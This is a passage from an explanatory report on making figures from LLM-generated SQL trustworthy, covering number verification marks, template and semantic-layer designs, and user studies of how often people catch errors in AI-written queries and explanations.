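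The display program adds the marks itself, so a model cannot fake one by typing a tick. Solatorio proves that no number gets a mark unless it matches a stored value under the policy. But the comparison covers only the number, not the words around it. If the model writes "Net revenue in March was 360" but uses the tag for gross revenue, the number matches the stored gross revenue figure and gets the mark. Placeholders have the same weakness. A system can reduce the risk by showing the stored description, "gross revenue, March", next to the number.

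PCN also leaves fabricated figures on the screen, because it still shows numbers without a tag, so users have to know that a missing mark matters. Solatorio does not report how reliably models add the tags or how people interpret the marks. A stricter product could hide every unmarked number, but this would also remove harmless ones.

### Rounding and a derived percentage

Suppose the shop's queries have returned gross revenue for March (`c1`, 360) and the refunds on those orders (`c2`, 85). The model drafts this sentence:

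```
Gross revenue in March was <claim id="c1">360</claim>,
and refunds took back 23.6% of it.
```

The display program finds that `c1` is 360 and marks the number as verified. But no query returned 23.6, so the model has no tag for it, and the percentage appears unmarked, just as an invented one would. If the model used the tag for `c2`, the program would show a warning because 23.6 is not 85.

Solatorio leaves percentages, totals and other derived values to future work and suggests having software verify the calculation from the stored values. In this case, the model could submit the formula `c3 = 100 * c2 / c1`. A program would compute 23.6111… and store it as `c3`, and the model would tag the percentage with that identifier. The outcome then depends on the policy and the formula:

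| Number in the sentence | Calculation behind the tag | Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.6% | 100 × 85 ÷ 360 = 23.611… | Exact | Warning |
| 23.6% | 100 × 85 ÷ 360 = 23.611… | One decimal place | Verified |
| 24% | 100 × 85 ÷ 360 = 23.611… | One decimal place | Warning |
| 24% | 100 × 85 ÷ 360 = 23.611… | Whole number | Verified |
| 30.9% | 100 × 85 ÷ 275 = 30.909… | One decimal place | Verified |

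The last row is wrong because the model divided by net revenue, but the sentence is about gross revenue. The software did the arithmetic correctly, so only someone who reads the formula could find the mistake.

PCN's rounding rule can pass wrong figures because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. Under the whole-number policy, a sentence with 24.4% would also pass against the stored value of 23.611, because both round to 24. Rounding only the stored value, to as many decimal places as the sentence shows, would be safer.

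### DataGemma and public statistics

A year earlier, Google had tried to tie a model's numbers to a trusted source with a set of models called DataGemma. The source was Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods for doing this.

In retrieval-interleaved generation, the model writes its own number and, beside it, a question for Data Commons. Software looks up the answer and shows it next to the model's number. In retrieval-augmented generation, a small model turns the user's question into several requests for data. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then writes the answer with the resulting tables in its prompt.

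The researchers tested both on 101 questions. With the interleaved method, the model's own numbers were right only 5% to 17% of the time, and the numbers from Data Commons were right about 58% of the time. Many errors arose because the lookup returned a related statistic, often when Data Commons did not have the exact one. With the tables in its prompt, the larger model quoted their numbers correctly 99% of the time, but 6% to 20% of the conclusions it drew from them were wrong. It used the retrieved statistics in only 24% to 29% of its answers, partly because Data Commons lacked the relevant data.

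Today's models would do better on all of this. Even in 2024, models could copy a number from a table with few errors, but they were less reliable at finding the number that answered the question.

### "Never the Number"

Placeholders and tags control how a number gets from the query result into the sentence, but the model still writes the query. In *Never the Number*, Wu goes further with a rule that a language model may influence which question the system answers but never the value it returns. The design divides the work into four roles:

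| Role | Task | Language model allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Records what the user has specified and leaves the gaps open | Yes |
| Elicitor | Asks the user for what is missing | Yes |
| Grounder | Matches the request to a question the system can answer, or reports failure | No |
| Compiler | Turns that question into a query, always the same one | No |

Suppose the shop's manager types "March revenue". The interpreter records the month, and the elicitor prompts the manager to choose gross or net. The manager replies "net", and the grounder finds a matching template, "What was net revenue in [month]?" The system displays "What was net revenue in March?" and waits for the manager to agree, much as RENDEZVOUS did in the 1970s. The compiler then puts the month into SQL that an analyst wrote in advance, and the database returns 275.

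If the manager asks about the northern region, the grounder reports failure because no template has a place for a region, and the system lists similar questions it can answer. Wu calls this structural abstention. PRECISE also refused questions it could not match in full. Unlike a confidence threshold, this kind of refusal does not depend on an estimate of whether an answer is right, because the system has no way to express the question.

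In a more difficult example from Wu, a user asks for the combined sales of premium-tier and standard authorised stores, but some stores belong to both classes, so adding the two totals counts them twice. A model that writes SQL freely would combine the classes in some way and return a plausible number. Wu's system detects the overlap and prompts the user to query one class at a time. This avoids combining them by a method the user isn't told about, but many users would probably just want each store counted once, which the system cannot do.

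The rule does not prevent every wrong figure. A user may agree to the restated question without reading it carefully, and a mistake in a template affects every answer that uses it. Wu also allows a language model to word the reply, and the model could change 275 to 257 unless software inserts the value.

The main drawback is limited coverage. Wu led work on a system of this kind at Apple between 2021 and 2024, and sales staff there used it for about two years. It had a few thousand templates, and somebody had to write each one. Wu recommends the design only where users cannot check the query, where the same kinds of question keep coming up, and where a wrong figure does more harm than a refusal. An analyst exploring unfamiliar data is better off with a model that can write any query.

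By the end of that period, Wu's team was replacing the templates with an agent that used tools to look up product and shop names and then wrote its own SQL. The database still did the arithmetic, but the model was again influencing the value through the query, which breaks the rule. The change suggests that limited coverage was hard to accept even in a setting that suited the design.

The case study shows that such a system can run in a real company, but not how well it works. Wu omits all accuracy and usage figures for confidentiality, and the team never measured what share of requests the system answered directly, clarified or turned down. Wu argues that the proper test would compare how often users notice errors in this kind of system and in one that generates SQL freely. Wu knows of no study that has done this.

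### Semantic layers and pre-approved queries

Companies can apply the same idea with less rigid tools. The simplest is a pre-approved query. An analyst writes and reviews all of it except for blanks such as the month, and the model only picks the query and fills in the blanks. Wu's templates are a large collection of such queries.

A semantic layer is more flexible because it stores definitions that software can combine. The shop's definition of net revenue might look like this in simplified form:

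```
metric:   net_revenue
value:    sum of orders.amount, minus sum of refunds.amount
date:     orders.month
filters:  month
```

To answer the manager's question, the model writes a short request for `net_revenue` with the month set to March. An ordinary program, the compiler, then builds the SQL from the definition. If the compiler totals orders and refunds separately, the faulty join that returned 175 cannot occur. A request for the northern region produces an error because the definition has no such filter. But the compiler has to handle joins correctly, and two of five products in the survey by Huang and colleagues did not.

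Some companies use the term "semantic layer" for something weaker, a document of definitions that the model reads along with the question. The model then writes the SQL itself and may ignore the document. In tests on 100 reporting questions, Pillai found that definitions alone did not make the generated queries respect row-level security, the rules about which rows each employee may see. Enforcing those rules required an explicit access policy and a check of every query against it.

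### How much written definitions help

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested the document version. They used a public dataset about a fictional retailer, with 25 tables and 100 questions of increasing difficulty. Three models each answered every question twice, once with only the schema and once with an added document of about 9,000 characters. The document, written by an analyst, explained how to calculate measures such as gross margin, which table to use for sales, and what certain codes meant. The models had one attempt per question and could not look at the data first.

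Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the test, also judged whether each result matched that of a reference query. One reference query exceeded the database's memory limit, which left 99 questions:

| Model | Schema only | Schema and document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
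| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The improvement is statistically significant for every model, but the differences between models in each condition are not. Many of the gains came from facts that the schema does not show. For example, one table held a daily count of the stock in each shop. Without the document, models often added the daily counts together and got a total about a thousand times too high.

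The authors work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, and several features of the test favour the document. The analyst had already seen the dataset, though not the final questions. Many of the questions deliberately depended on quirks of the data that the document explained, and a system that could explore the tables might have discovered some of these itself. However, Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which an agent with tools and equivalent definitions did no better than a model with only the schema, though they give few details.

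The models wrote all the SQL and no compiler enforced the definitions, so the test is not evidence for the stronger kind of semantic layer. Even with the document, nearly a third of the answers were wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev did not count the silent errors, so the test does not show whether the remaining errors were easier to notice.

Most of the tests they cite of commercial semantic layers also come from vendors. According to their summary, dbt Labs, another seller of semantic layers, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 84% when it wrote SQL and 100% through a semantic layer. When the model failed with the semantic layer, it usually refused to answer, whereas with generated SQL it usually gave a wrong number confidently. If that holds elsewhere, it is a stronger argument for a compiler than the higher score is, because a user can see a refusal.

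They also cite two results from outside the industry that sells these products, though neither tested a commercial semantic layer. On the BIRD benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 35% to 55% when it received a sentence of background knowledge with each question. In a study of 60 drug-safety questions about data from Bayer, its accuracy rose from 8% to 78% when it received a document about the business context. Both results came from an old model, but they make it likely that written definitions help, even if the size of the benefit in vendors' own tests is uncertain.

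### CoeusBI at Baidu

Writing and maintaining a semantic layer is a lot of work for a large company. *CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese internet company Baidu that automates much of this work. Thousands of employees use the system every day, in departments including search, video and advertising.

Joins are the main difficulty. In one Baidu department, 91% of the reference queries needed one. To handle joins, CoeusBI has an AI agent prepare views before anyone asks a question. A view is a saved query that users can treat as a single table, so a question about several tables becomes a question about one view. The views are wide, averaging 219 columns in one department, so the system first searches for the views and columns that a question needs.

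A language model then describes the request in an intermediate form that doesn't depend on any particular database. For a follow-up question, another component determines whether to edit the previous description or start again. Finally, a compiler turns the description into SQL for whichever database holds the data, always producing the same SQL from the same description.

Lian and colleagues say that this removes the risk of hallucination from the final SQL step, and that the system is more accurate than existing methods on public and Baidu data. The compiler cannot invent a column or misspell a command. But a language model still chooses the columns and conditions, so it could choose gross revenue when the user wants net revenue.

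The automatic views also bring back a risk that Wu's design avoids by having people write the templates. If an agent built the shop's faulty join into a view, a compiler could return 175 for every question about March revenue, even if the compiler itself worked correctly. Having an analyst review the views would be worthwhile, and would take much less work than checking every query, because a company has far fewer views than questions.

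### A bound figure can still answer the wrong question

A company can make the first premise true with existing technology. The database or another program has to do every calculation, software has to insert every number, and the display has to block any number without a source. The model can still write the SQL, so the company doesn't need a semantic layer or a limited set of questions. The premise is not true of products that show a query but let the model type the numbers, even if the model rarely invents a number.

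Some claims about quantities, such as "refunds nearly doubled" or "March was our best month", contain no digits for the software to check, so the system would also have to detect and verify them. DataGemma's results suggest that this matters, because the larger model made far more mistakes in its conclusions than in the numbers it quoted.

A number with a genuine source can still mislead. If a query filters on the northern warehouse instead of the northern region, its result, 75, passes all these checks, and PCN marks it as verified. Solatorio warns that people may think the mark guarantees that the whole answer is correct. In that case, binding the number would make the manager less likely to open the query and notice `warehouse = 'North'`.

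## Do people who see the SQL catch its errors?

When a query filters on the northern warehouse instead of the northern region, someone has to spot the wrong condition in the SQL. The protection this check gives depends on the miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers that readers accept as right.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. Readers miss 60 of the wrong answers and accept all 900 right ones. The miss rate is 60%. Of the 960 answers they accept, 60, or 6.25%, are wrong.

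In general, let *e* be the share of all answers that are wrong, *m* the miss rate, and *a* the share of right answers that readers accept. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

*em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)*a*)

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call this share "false trust". The table shows how it changes if readers accept every right answer:

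| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Miss rate | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 6.25% |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 2% |
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 1.2% |

An unchecked system that is right 98% of the time leaves users with about as many errors as one that is right 90% of the time and has readers who catch four errors in five. Checking also has a drawback if readers reject right answers. If they rejected 90 of the 900 right answers in the example, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise to 6.9%, and somebody would have to redo the 90.

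False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, depends heavily on how many of all the answers are wrong, so a figure from an experiment may not apply to an office. Palod and colleagues had people judge AI answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and half of the answers were wrong. The group that saw no explanations accepted 53% of the wrong answers and 61% of the right ones, so about 47% of the answers it accepted were wrong. At the same acceptance rates, but with only one answer in ten wrong, its false trust would have been about 9%. The miss rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept, applies more readily to an office, although readers who seldom meet an error may stop looking for one.

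### Analysts who read SQL and analysts who write it

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) compared people who checked generated SQL with people who wrote their own. They recruited 20 freelancers who knew SQL, mostly working analysts, and gave each the same 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Ten used a commercial text-to-SQL product running on GPT-4o, which they call SQL-LLM. It showed each query in an editor and ran it only when the user pressed a button, so users could read and correct the SQL first. The other ten wrote SQL by hand in Snowflake's ordinary editor. Every question came with a hint that named the columns and operators to use, which removed most of the ambiguity.

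| Submitted answers | SQL-LLM | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 (46%) | 77 (64%) |
| Wrong, but ran and returned a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
| Wrong, with an error message or an empty result | 16 | 14 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, type of failure unclear | 4 | 2 |

The SQL-LLM group spent 31% less time per question but got fewer questions right, so the two groups produced about the same number of right answers per hour (4.6 with SQL-LLM and 4.2 by hand).

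More than half of the SQL-LLM group's 65 wrong answers were silent errors. Excluding visible and unclear failures, 38% of the group's 89 normal-looking answers were wrong, compared with 25% for SQL written by hand.

One of these errors was in a very simple query. The question was "How many authors are named Adam?", and four of the ten SQL-LLM users submitted a query with a condition like this one:

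```sql
WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'
```

The `%` sign stands for any text, so the condition also matches Douglas Adams and Abigail Adams. The query returned 39, but the right answer was 21. No join or calculation hid the mistake. A reader could have caught it by thinking of surnames that contain "Adam", but the number 39 gave no reason to do so.

Participants' remarks while they worked were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of 11 people. In the SQL-LLM group, participants made at least one satisfied remark on 23 of the recorded tasks and got 10 of those wrong. In the other group, they did so on 75 tasks and got 26 wrong, about the same rate as on tasks without a satisfied remark. Some of these remarks were about a single step rather than the final answer. Confusion was more informative, because people who voiced it solved fewer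 tasks in both groups. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the errors, since wrong answers took longer on average than right ones.

The experiment does not prove that the AI made people less accurate. If the two interfaces were equally good, a gap this large would still appear by chance in about 8% of such experiments (p = 0.08). The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 39 percentage points to a gain of 2. SQL-LLM timed out on 11 of one participant's 12 questions, and all 11 count as wrong although there was no figure to check. Excluding that participant shrinks the gap from 18 points to 14 (p = 0.14). Accepting answers that follow the Adam question's hint literally widens it to 22 points. Taken literally, the hint excluded an author named Adam-Troy Castro, whom the reference query counted.

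A more serious limit is that the study cannot show how often users missed errors, because Ipeirotis and Zheng did not plant any and have no record of the queries that GPT-4o first proposed. Its users got 46% of the questions right, which would mean they corrected many of its mistakes if GPT-4o had first got 30% right, but made its answers worse if it had got 70% right. The researchers also paid everyone a fixed $100, so participants lost no money by submitting a doubtful answer.

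The study's history is another reason for caution. The first version, from 2025, reported the opposite result on accuracy. When Ipeirotis and Zheng rebuilt the analysis from the raw data, they could not trace the earlier figures to graded queries and replaced them in a 2026 revision.

### Errors in SQL that people write themselves

People who wrote every query by hand still got 36% of the questions wrong, so an AI system should be compared with analysts who also make mistakes. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite a collection of more than 33,000 student queries, many of which ran normally but had contradictory conditions or lacked a join condition. They also cite BIRD's own test of database engineers and students, who scored 93%. That score is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with BIRD's reference queries, many of which are wrong.

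The reference queries are also evidence about human error. Jin and colleagues' audit of a BIRD subset counted unclear questions as well as bad SQL. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes two corrected versions of the same subset. One changes only the SQL, leaving even ambiguous questions as they were, and replaces 16% of the reference queries. The other also corrects the questions and the background information, and replaces 26.5%.

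So about one in six of these queries was wrong even for the question as written, though an expert had reviewed and passed each one. Unlike most people who read an AI's answer, the reviewers knew SQL and were assigned to find mistakes. Nobody recorded how many errors they caught, so this does not give a miss rate either, but it shows that wrong SQL can get past a qualified reader who is looking for errors.

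### Repairing a query that is known to be wrong

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, studied a different task, repairing faulty queries. They gave 26 people queries that text-to-SQL models had written for questions from the Spider benchmark, all of them wrong. After a tutorial on fixing errors, participants had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as they could. Nine participants knew little or no SQL, ten had intermediate knowledge and seven were experienced.

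When participants edited the SQL directly, 55% of their repairs were correct. With one of three support tools (a step-by-step explanation, a diagram of the query or a chatbot), the figure was between 53% and 60%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82). The difficulty of the query mattered much more:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 64% | 64% | 21% |
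| Average with and without tools | 73% | 63% | 30% |

Ning and colleagues left out Spider's most difficult queries, and even those are simpler than much of the SQL that companies use. Readers who can repair most easy queries may therefore struggle to repair a company's longer ones.

The type of error seems to matter too. The researchers conclude that people do better when the mistake is in one place, such as a wrong value in a condition, than when it involves several tables. The paper gives two considerably different sets of accuracy figures by type of error, but in both, participants repaired fewer faulty joins (40% or 48%) than faulty `WHERE` conditions (46% or 56%).

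The researchers excluded queries that participants skipped, which were less than a tenth of the total. Counting them all as failures could lower the 55% to about 50%. The researchers also counted a task as direct editing whenever a participant ignored the tool provided. Experienced users ignored the explanations and diagrams about half the time and novices seldom did, so this rule put more of the experts' work than the novices' into the direct-editing group and may have hidden a benefit of the tools.

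Repairing a query is easier than checking one unprompted in one respect, because the person repairing it already knows it is wrong. If someone tells the shop's manager that the query behind the figure of 175 is wrong, the manager will search it until something looks suspicious. Without that warning, the manager first needs a reason to doubt 175, and the figure itself provides none. The 45% of failed repairs should therefore not be read as a miss rate.

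In another respect, the experiment's task is harder than judging a figure, because it requires repairing the query. A manager may see that the join leaves out order 2 and reject the figure, but not know how to write a query that includes it. The experiment would count that as a failed repair. The true miss rate for such queries could therefore be higher or lower than 45%. The experiment also contained no correct queries, so it did not measure how often readers reject a right answer.

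In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with recent models. Sixteen people, half of them with less than a year of SQL experience, tried to repair four difficult queries. They could use ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) on three and only a search engine on the other, with up to 20 minutes for each query.

Participants finished 37 of 59 attempts, and 13 of the 37 finished queries were still wrong. This is closer to a miss rate than Ning and colleagues' result, because participants had judged each of the 13 good enough to submit. Thirteen of the 16 participants traced a query clause by clause at some point, and 13 ran one to see whether the output looked right, but only three compared individual rows of the output with the requirements. Participants spent a median of 1.3 minutes checking a repair, compared with 5.5 minutes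 understanding the problem.

With ChatGPT's help, participants got 23 of 32 finished queries right. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 got 90% to 100% right when the researchers asked it to debug the faulty query. One reason for the difference is that participants often told the model too little. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the requirements nor the schema, sometimes because the participant wanted a hint rather than a solution. For queries this difficult, asking a strong model to check the SQL may catch more errors than asking a person to read it. But the model needs the user's actual requirements, which a system lacks if it has misinterpreted the question.

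### What analysts look at when they check

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professionals at a large software company decide whether Python analyses written by OpenAI's Code Interpreter were correct. Participants could see the code, a plain-language explanation, the original data and the intermediate tables, and could sort and filter the tables. The researchers described the analyses as the work of an intern unsure of the result, and began with a practice task that contained an error, so everyone was on guard.

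The participants checked 52 analyses, 39 of which contained an error, and noticed at least one possible problem in 34 of the 52. Gu and colleagues do not say how many of those 34 were faulty. The participants noticed nothing in the other 18, and since only 13 of the 52 analyses were correct, at least 5 of those 18 must have been faulty. Between 5 and 18 of the 39 faulty analyses (13% to 46%) therefore raised no concern. The miss rate could be higher than this range suggests, since a participant may have worried about something harmless and overlooked the real error.

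In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began by reading the AI's explanation or code, often glancing at the tables as well. After noticing a possible problem, they more often turned to the data to confirm it.

Some errors were visible only in the data. When asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, the AI selected the brand "Nivea" and left out "Nivea Men", which the table listed as a separate brand. The condition looks right in the code, but participants could find the missing brand by searching the table. If a product displays only the query, this error is almost impossible to catch for anyone who does not already know how the company labels its brands.

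Reading the code sometimes persuaded people that a wrong answer was right. One analyst checked a count of returned purchases in which the AI had counted units instead of distinct products. The analyst worked out the expected result from the AI's explanation and code, then accepted the AI's answer because it matched. Another doubted a table of flights but felt reassured after comparing the explanation and code with the data. In both cases the code accurately recorded what the AI had done, and the analysts took the match between the procedure and the result as a sign that the procedure was right.

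To avoid this, a reader can decide what the query should do before looking at it. The shop's manager might write down "March orders, minus refunds, north only" and then look for each part in the SQL. Several participants planned their checks similarly, but Gu and colleagues did not measure whether this led to fewer mistakes.

### Planted errors

An experiment could directly measure how often people miss errors by mixing wrong queries with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones each reader accepts. Ipeirotis and Zheng recommend such an experiment, with the SQL shown to some participants and hidden from others. No published study seems to have done this for SQL.

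Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, come closest, with Python. They took ten statements about visits to an online shop from an answer by a chatbot they had built, and planted errors in four. One group of 30 people saw only the statements. Another 30 also saw the code and its printed output. Both groups rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), with these averages:

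| | Wrong statements | Right statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| Code and output visible | 0.03 | 2.40 |

People found the wrong statements at least as believable as the right ones when they could not see the code, but rated the right ones much higher when they could. This is the best evidence that showing the code helps, and it is especially striking because 16 of the 30 people who saw the code were beginners at programming or had never programmed.

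But an average of 0.03, the middle of the scale, could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the readers rejected the wrong statements and half accepted them. Readers could also spot two of the four errors without understanding code. In one, the output showed that the United States had 1,844 times as many visits as Colombia, but the statement gave the figure as "over 2,000 times". The other two errors came from a missing filter, as when a statement about customers aged 45 to 70 used data on customers of all ages. The shop's query for the northern region, which returns 275, has the same fault. Law and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately, so readers may have caught the misquoted numbers and missed the absent filters.

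Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), automatic checks by a language model stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the confidence score that includes these checks stopped only 44% of the system's own wrong answers. The same could be true of human readers, so a good experiment would use mistakes that a model made.

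Such a study would also have to be large. To distinguish a miss rate of 60% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards, researchers need nearly 400 wrong answers in each group. If one answer in ten is wrong, as in the example at the start, each group has to read almost 4,000 answers. At 12 questions per person, that is over 300 people per group, compared with ten in Ipeirotis and Zheng's study. This helps explain why experimenters make so many of the answers wrong, even though doing so puts participants on their guard.

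### How much protection reading gives

Some people who can read SQL recognise some of the errors in a query, but the experiments show that SQL readers do not do this reliably. Analysts submitted wrong queries that were on their screens, including one with a single faulty condition, and experts approved wrong reference queries for a benchmark.

How often people miss errors is much less certain. The analysts in Gu and colleagues' study, who had a warning, the data and plenty of time, overlooked between 13% and 46% of the faulty analyses, if noticing any problem counts as a catch. NaLIR's users missed 78% of wrong answers when they had neither SQL nor an explanation. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and readers accept all the right ones, miss rates of 13%, 46% and 78% would leave 1.4%, 4.9% and 8% of accepted answers wrong. The miss rate for an analyst who reads the SQL at an ordinary working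 pace is probably between these extremes, but no experiment has tested that.

People who cannot read SQL get less from seeing it, and a plain-language description does not close the gap by itself. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) hid the code and gave marketing and sales staff a written description of each analysis. Despite repeated warnings and a bonus for finding flaws, the staff still missed serious ones.

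## Do explanations and citations help people catch errors?

A written description of an analysis, like the one in Virk and Liu's study, is one aid for people who do not read SQL. A system can also restate the query step by step, show the data after each step, run the query on a sample small enough to check by hand, or link each number in the answer to the calculation behind it.

### Explaining a query in steps

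The 2021 paper *DIY* presents a tool of the same name (short for Debug-It-Yourself) that combines several of these aids. It shows which words in the question correspond to which parts of the query, explains the query, and runs it on a small set of relevant rows. The user can roughly calculate the answer for those rows and compare it with the tool's answer. If the tool has matched a word to the wrong column, for example, the user can pick another from a drop-down menu.

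Whether a sample reveals an error depends on which rows it contains. If it contains only orders 1 and 2 from the shop, the faulty join is easy to spot, because the orders add up to 300 and the refunds to 25, yet the query returns 175 instead of 275. If it contains only order 3, the faulty query and the correct one both return 0. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of DIY's users were also confused because the sample gave different results from the full database.

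Their own tool, SQLucid, runs every step on the full database. It takes its explanations from an earlier system, STEPS, which splits a query into clauses and translates each one into English by fixed rules. For the shop's faulty join, the explanation would look something like this:

1. Merge the data in table orders and table refunds.
2. Keep the records where month is March.
3. Return the sum of the order amounts minus the sum of the refund amounts.

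Fixed rules produce these steps, so the steps include every condition in the query and add none. But nothing in them looks wrong, and most managers would not know that merging two tables can repeat or drop orders. When Tian and colleagues tried STEPS on three people, the participants had trouble with joins and with finding the columns the explanation mentioned.

SQLucid therefore adds two features. When the user points at the name of a table or column in the explanation, the tool displays and highlights it in the database. When the user clicks on a step, the tool shows the data after that step. It does this by building a temporary query from that step and all the earlier ones, filling any gaps with placeholders such as `SELECT *`. For step 2 of the faulty join, the manager would see three rows, with order 1 twice and order 2 missing. The error would be easy to notice in a table this small,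 but not in one with millions of rows.

A user who finds a mistake can rewrite the step in plain language, and a language model regenerates only the matching clause of the query. In an example from Tian and colleagues, someone asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022, and step 2 reads "Keep the records where month is January." The user changes this to January to March and adds a step for the year, which was missing from the query.

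A shorter alternative is to turn the whole query back into one question, as TQA did. Von Däniken reports that users' judgments of whether such a question means the same as their own are a good proxy for whether the system's answer is correct.

Neither method helps much with the query that used `warehouse = 'North'` for the northern region. "Keep the records where warehouse is North" is easier to read than the SQL but looks just as plausible.

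### What SQLucid's users got right

Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with DIY and with MISP, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about the parts of a query it rates as least certain. They rebuilt the older tools so that all three looked similar and generated SQL with the same model. Of the thirty university students who took part, fifteen had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and five were fluent. Each student had ten minutes with each tool to work through eight questions from the Spider benchmark, and could skip any that seemed too hard.

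| Tool | Questions completed (of 8) | Completed questions answered correctly | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 3.8 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 5.3 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 6.4 |

People who had never used SQL did almost as well with SQLucid as the experts, with 5.4 correct answers to the experts' 5.9. The two older tools did less well in the repair experiment by Ning and colleagues, where they brought no clear benefit over editing the SQL.

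The results also give a rough idea of how many errors remained. The first query was right for about 48% of questions with both SQLucid and DIY. If that also holds for the questions participants completed, about three in ten of the initially wrong queries were still wrong at the end with SQLucid (15% out of 52%), and about six in ten with DIY. These rates include both errors that participants missed and errors they noticed but failed to fix.

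Participants in the study probably found errors more easily because they had good reason to expect them. The model was wrong about half the time, and the tutorials taught participants how to correct it. They probably also benefited from a clear written task, whereas a manager may not have decided between gross and net revenue. Everyone had one of the three tools, so the study does not show how much the tools helped compared with the SQL alone.

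In a second study, eight people used SQLucid with some of its features turned off. They got 81.6% of their completed answers right with only the written steps and 84.3% when highlighting and intermediate results were added, a difference too small to mean much with eight people. The extra features did more for speed, raising the average number of completed questions from 4.9 to 6.4. They also did more for confidence, which has drawbacks as well as benefits if accuracy hardly changes. One participant wrote, "Intermediate results give me confidence about the final outcome."

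Even an expert user makes mistakes with such a tool. SQLucid's first author worked through 100 questions and got 89 right. Five of the 11 failures were misunderstandings, including a query that looked for people whose citizenship was "French" when the database uses "France".

### Judging an answer without being able to change it

SQLucid's users could edit a query and run it again. Many employees will only look at a figure and decide whether to use it. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (Rai, Weiland and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to this. Its participants were 97 students with no programming background. Each saw 30 questions from Spider with a model's answers, 13 of which were wrong. They could see the schema and a few sample rows, but not the SQL. They judged each answer right or wrong and then learned whether their judgement was correct.

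The participants saw one of three explanations. The first was a confidence score, the average of the probabilities the model had assigned to each piece of the query. The second also highlighted the words in the question that had influenced the model most. The third added a step-by-step account of the query in plain English, with data and a confidence score for the steps.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Time per question |
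|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 69% | 49% | 17 s |
| Score and highlighted words | 69% | 49% | 18 s |
| Score, words and steps | 73% | 45% | 36 s |

People given the fullest explanation took twice as long but still missed 55% of the wrong answers, slightly more than the other groups. Overall, participants judged 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

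If these rates held in an office where 10% of answers are wrong, checking would reduce the share of errors among accepted answers to 7.7%. People would also reject about 30% of the right answers, which is too many for such a small improvement.

All three groups trusted the system less after the study than before, and the middle group's trust changed least. Only that group's judgements improved during the study. Rai and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of explanation works best. The evidence for this is thin, because the three groups' overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point and the middle group's was the lowest.

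The confidence scores may have made the other information less useful. The scores were usually above 95% even when the model was wrong, and one participant was surprised to see it make a mistake at 99.99%. A reader who sees such a high score beside each step has little reason to check it. Tian and colleagues showed no scores, although seven of their participants asked for them.

The SQLucid group also had about a minute and a half per completed question, and some of its members knew SQL. These differences make it hard to say how well steps alone would work. But the study by Rai and colleagues shows that non-programmers given a plain-English account of a query can be little better at judging its result than if they had accepted every answer.

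### A citation for each calculation

A step-by-step explanation covers one query. When an answer contains several numbers from a long analysis, the reader also has to work out which steps produced each number. Law and colleagues designed their citations for this problem.

Their example comes from a real conversation with Google's Gemini about visitors to an online shop. Gemini reported that 31.30% of mobile users in South Africa gave up between putting an item in the cart and going to checkout. It used two separate pieces of code, one to calculate the share of visitors who added an item (67.3%) and the other to calculate the share who reached checkout (36%). The difference is 31.3 percentage points, so the figure is a share of all these visitors. A manager could easily mistake it for the share of people with something in their cart who gave up, which is 31.3 ÷ 67.3, or about 47%.

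In the system that Law and colleagues built, the AI agent fills in a reference table instead of writing free-form code. It uses nine kinds of operation, which the researchers chose with an experienced analyst. Four select a group of visits, for example by device or country, and five compute something about the group, such as an average or the share that reach each stage of a purchase. Each row of the table is a group, each column is a computation, and each cell stores the results and the steps that led to them.

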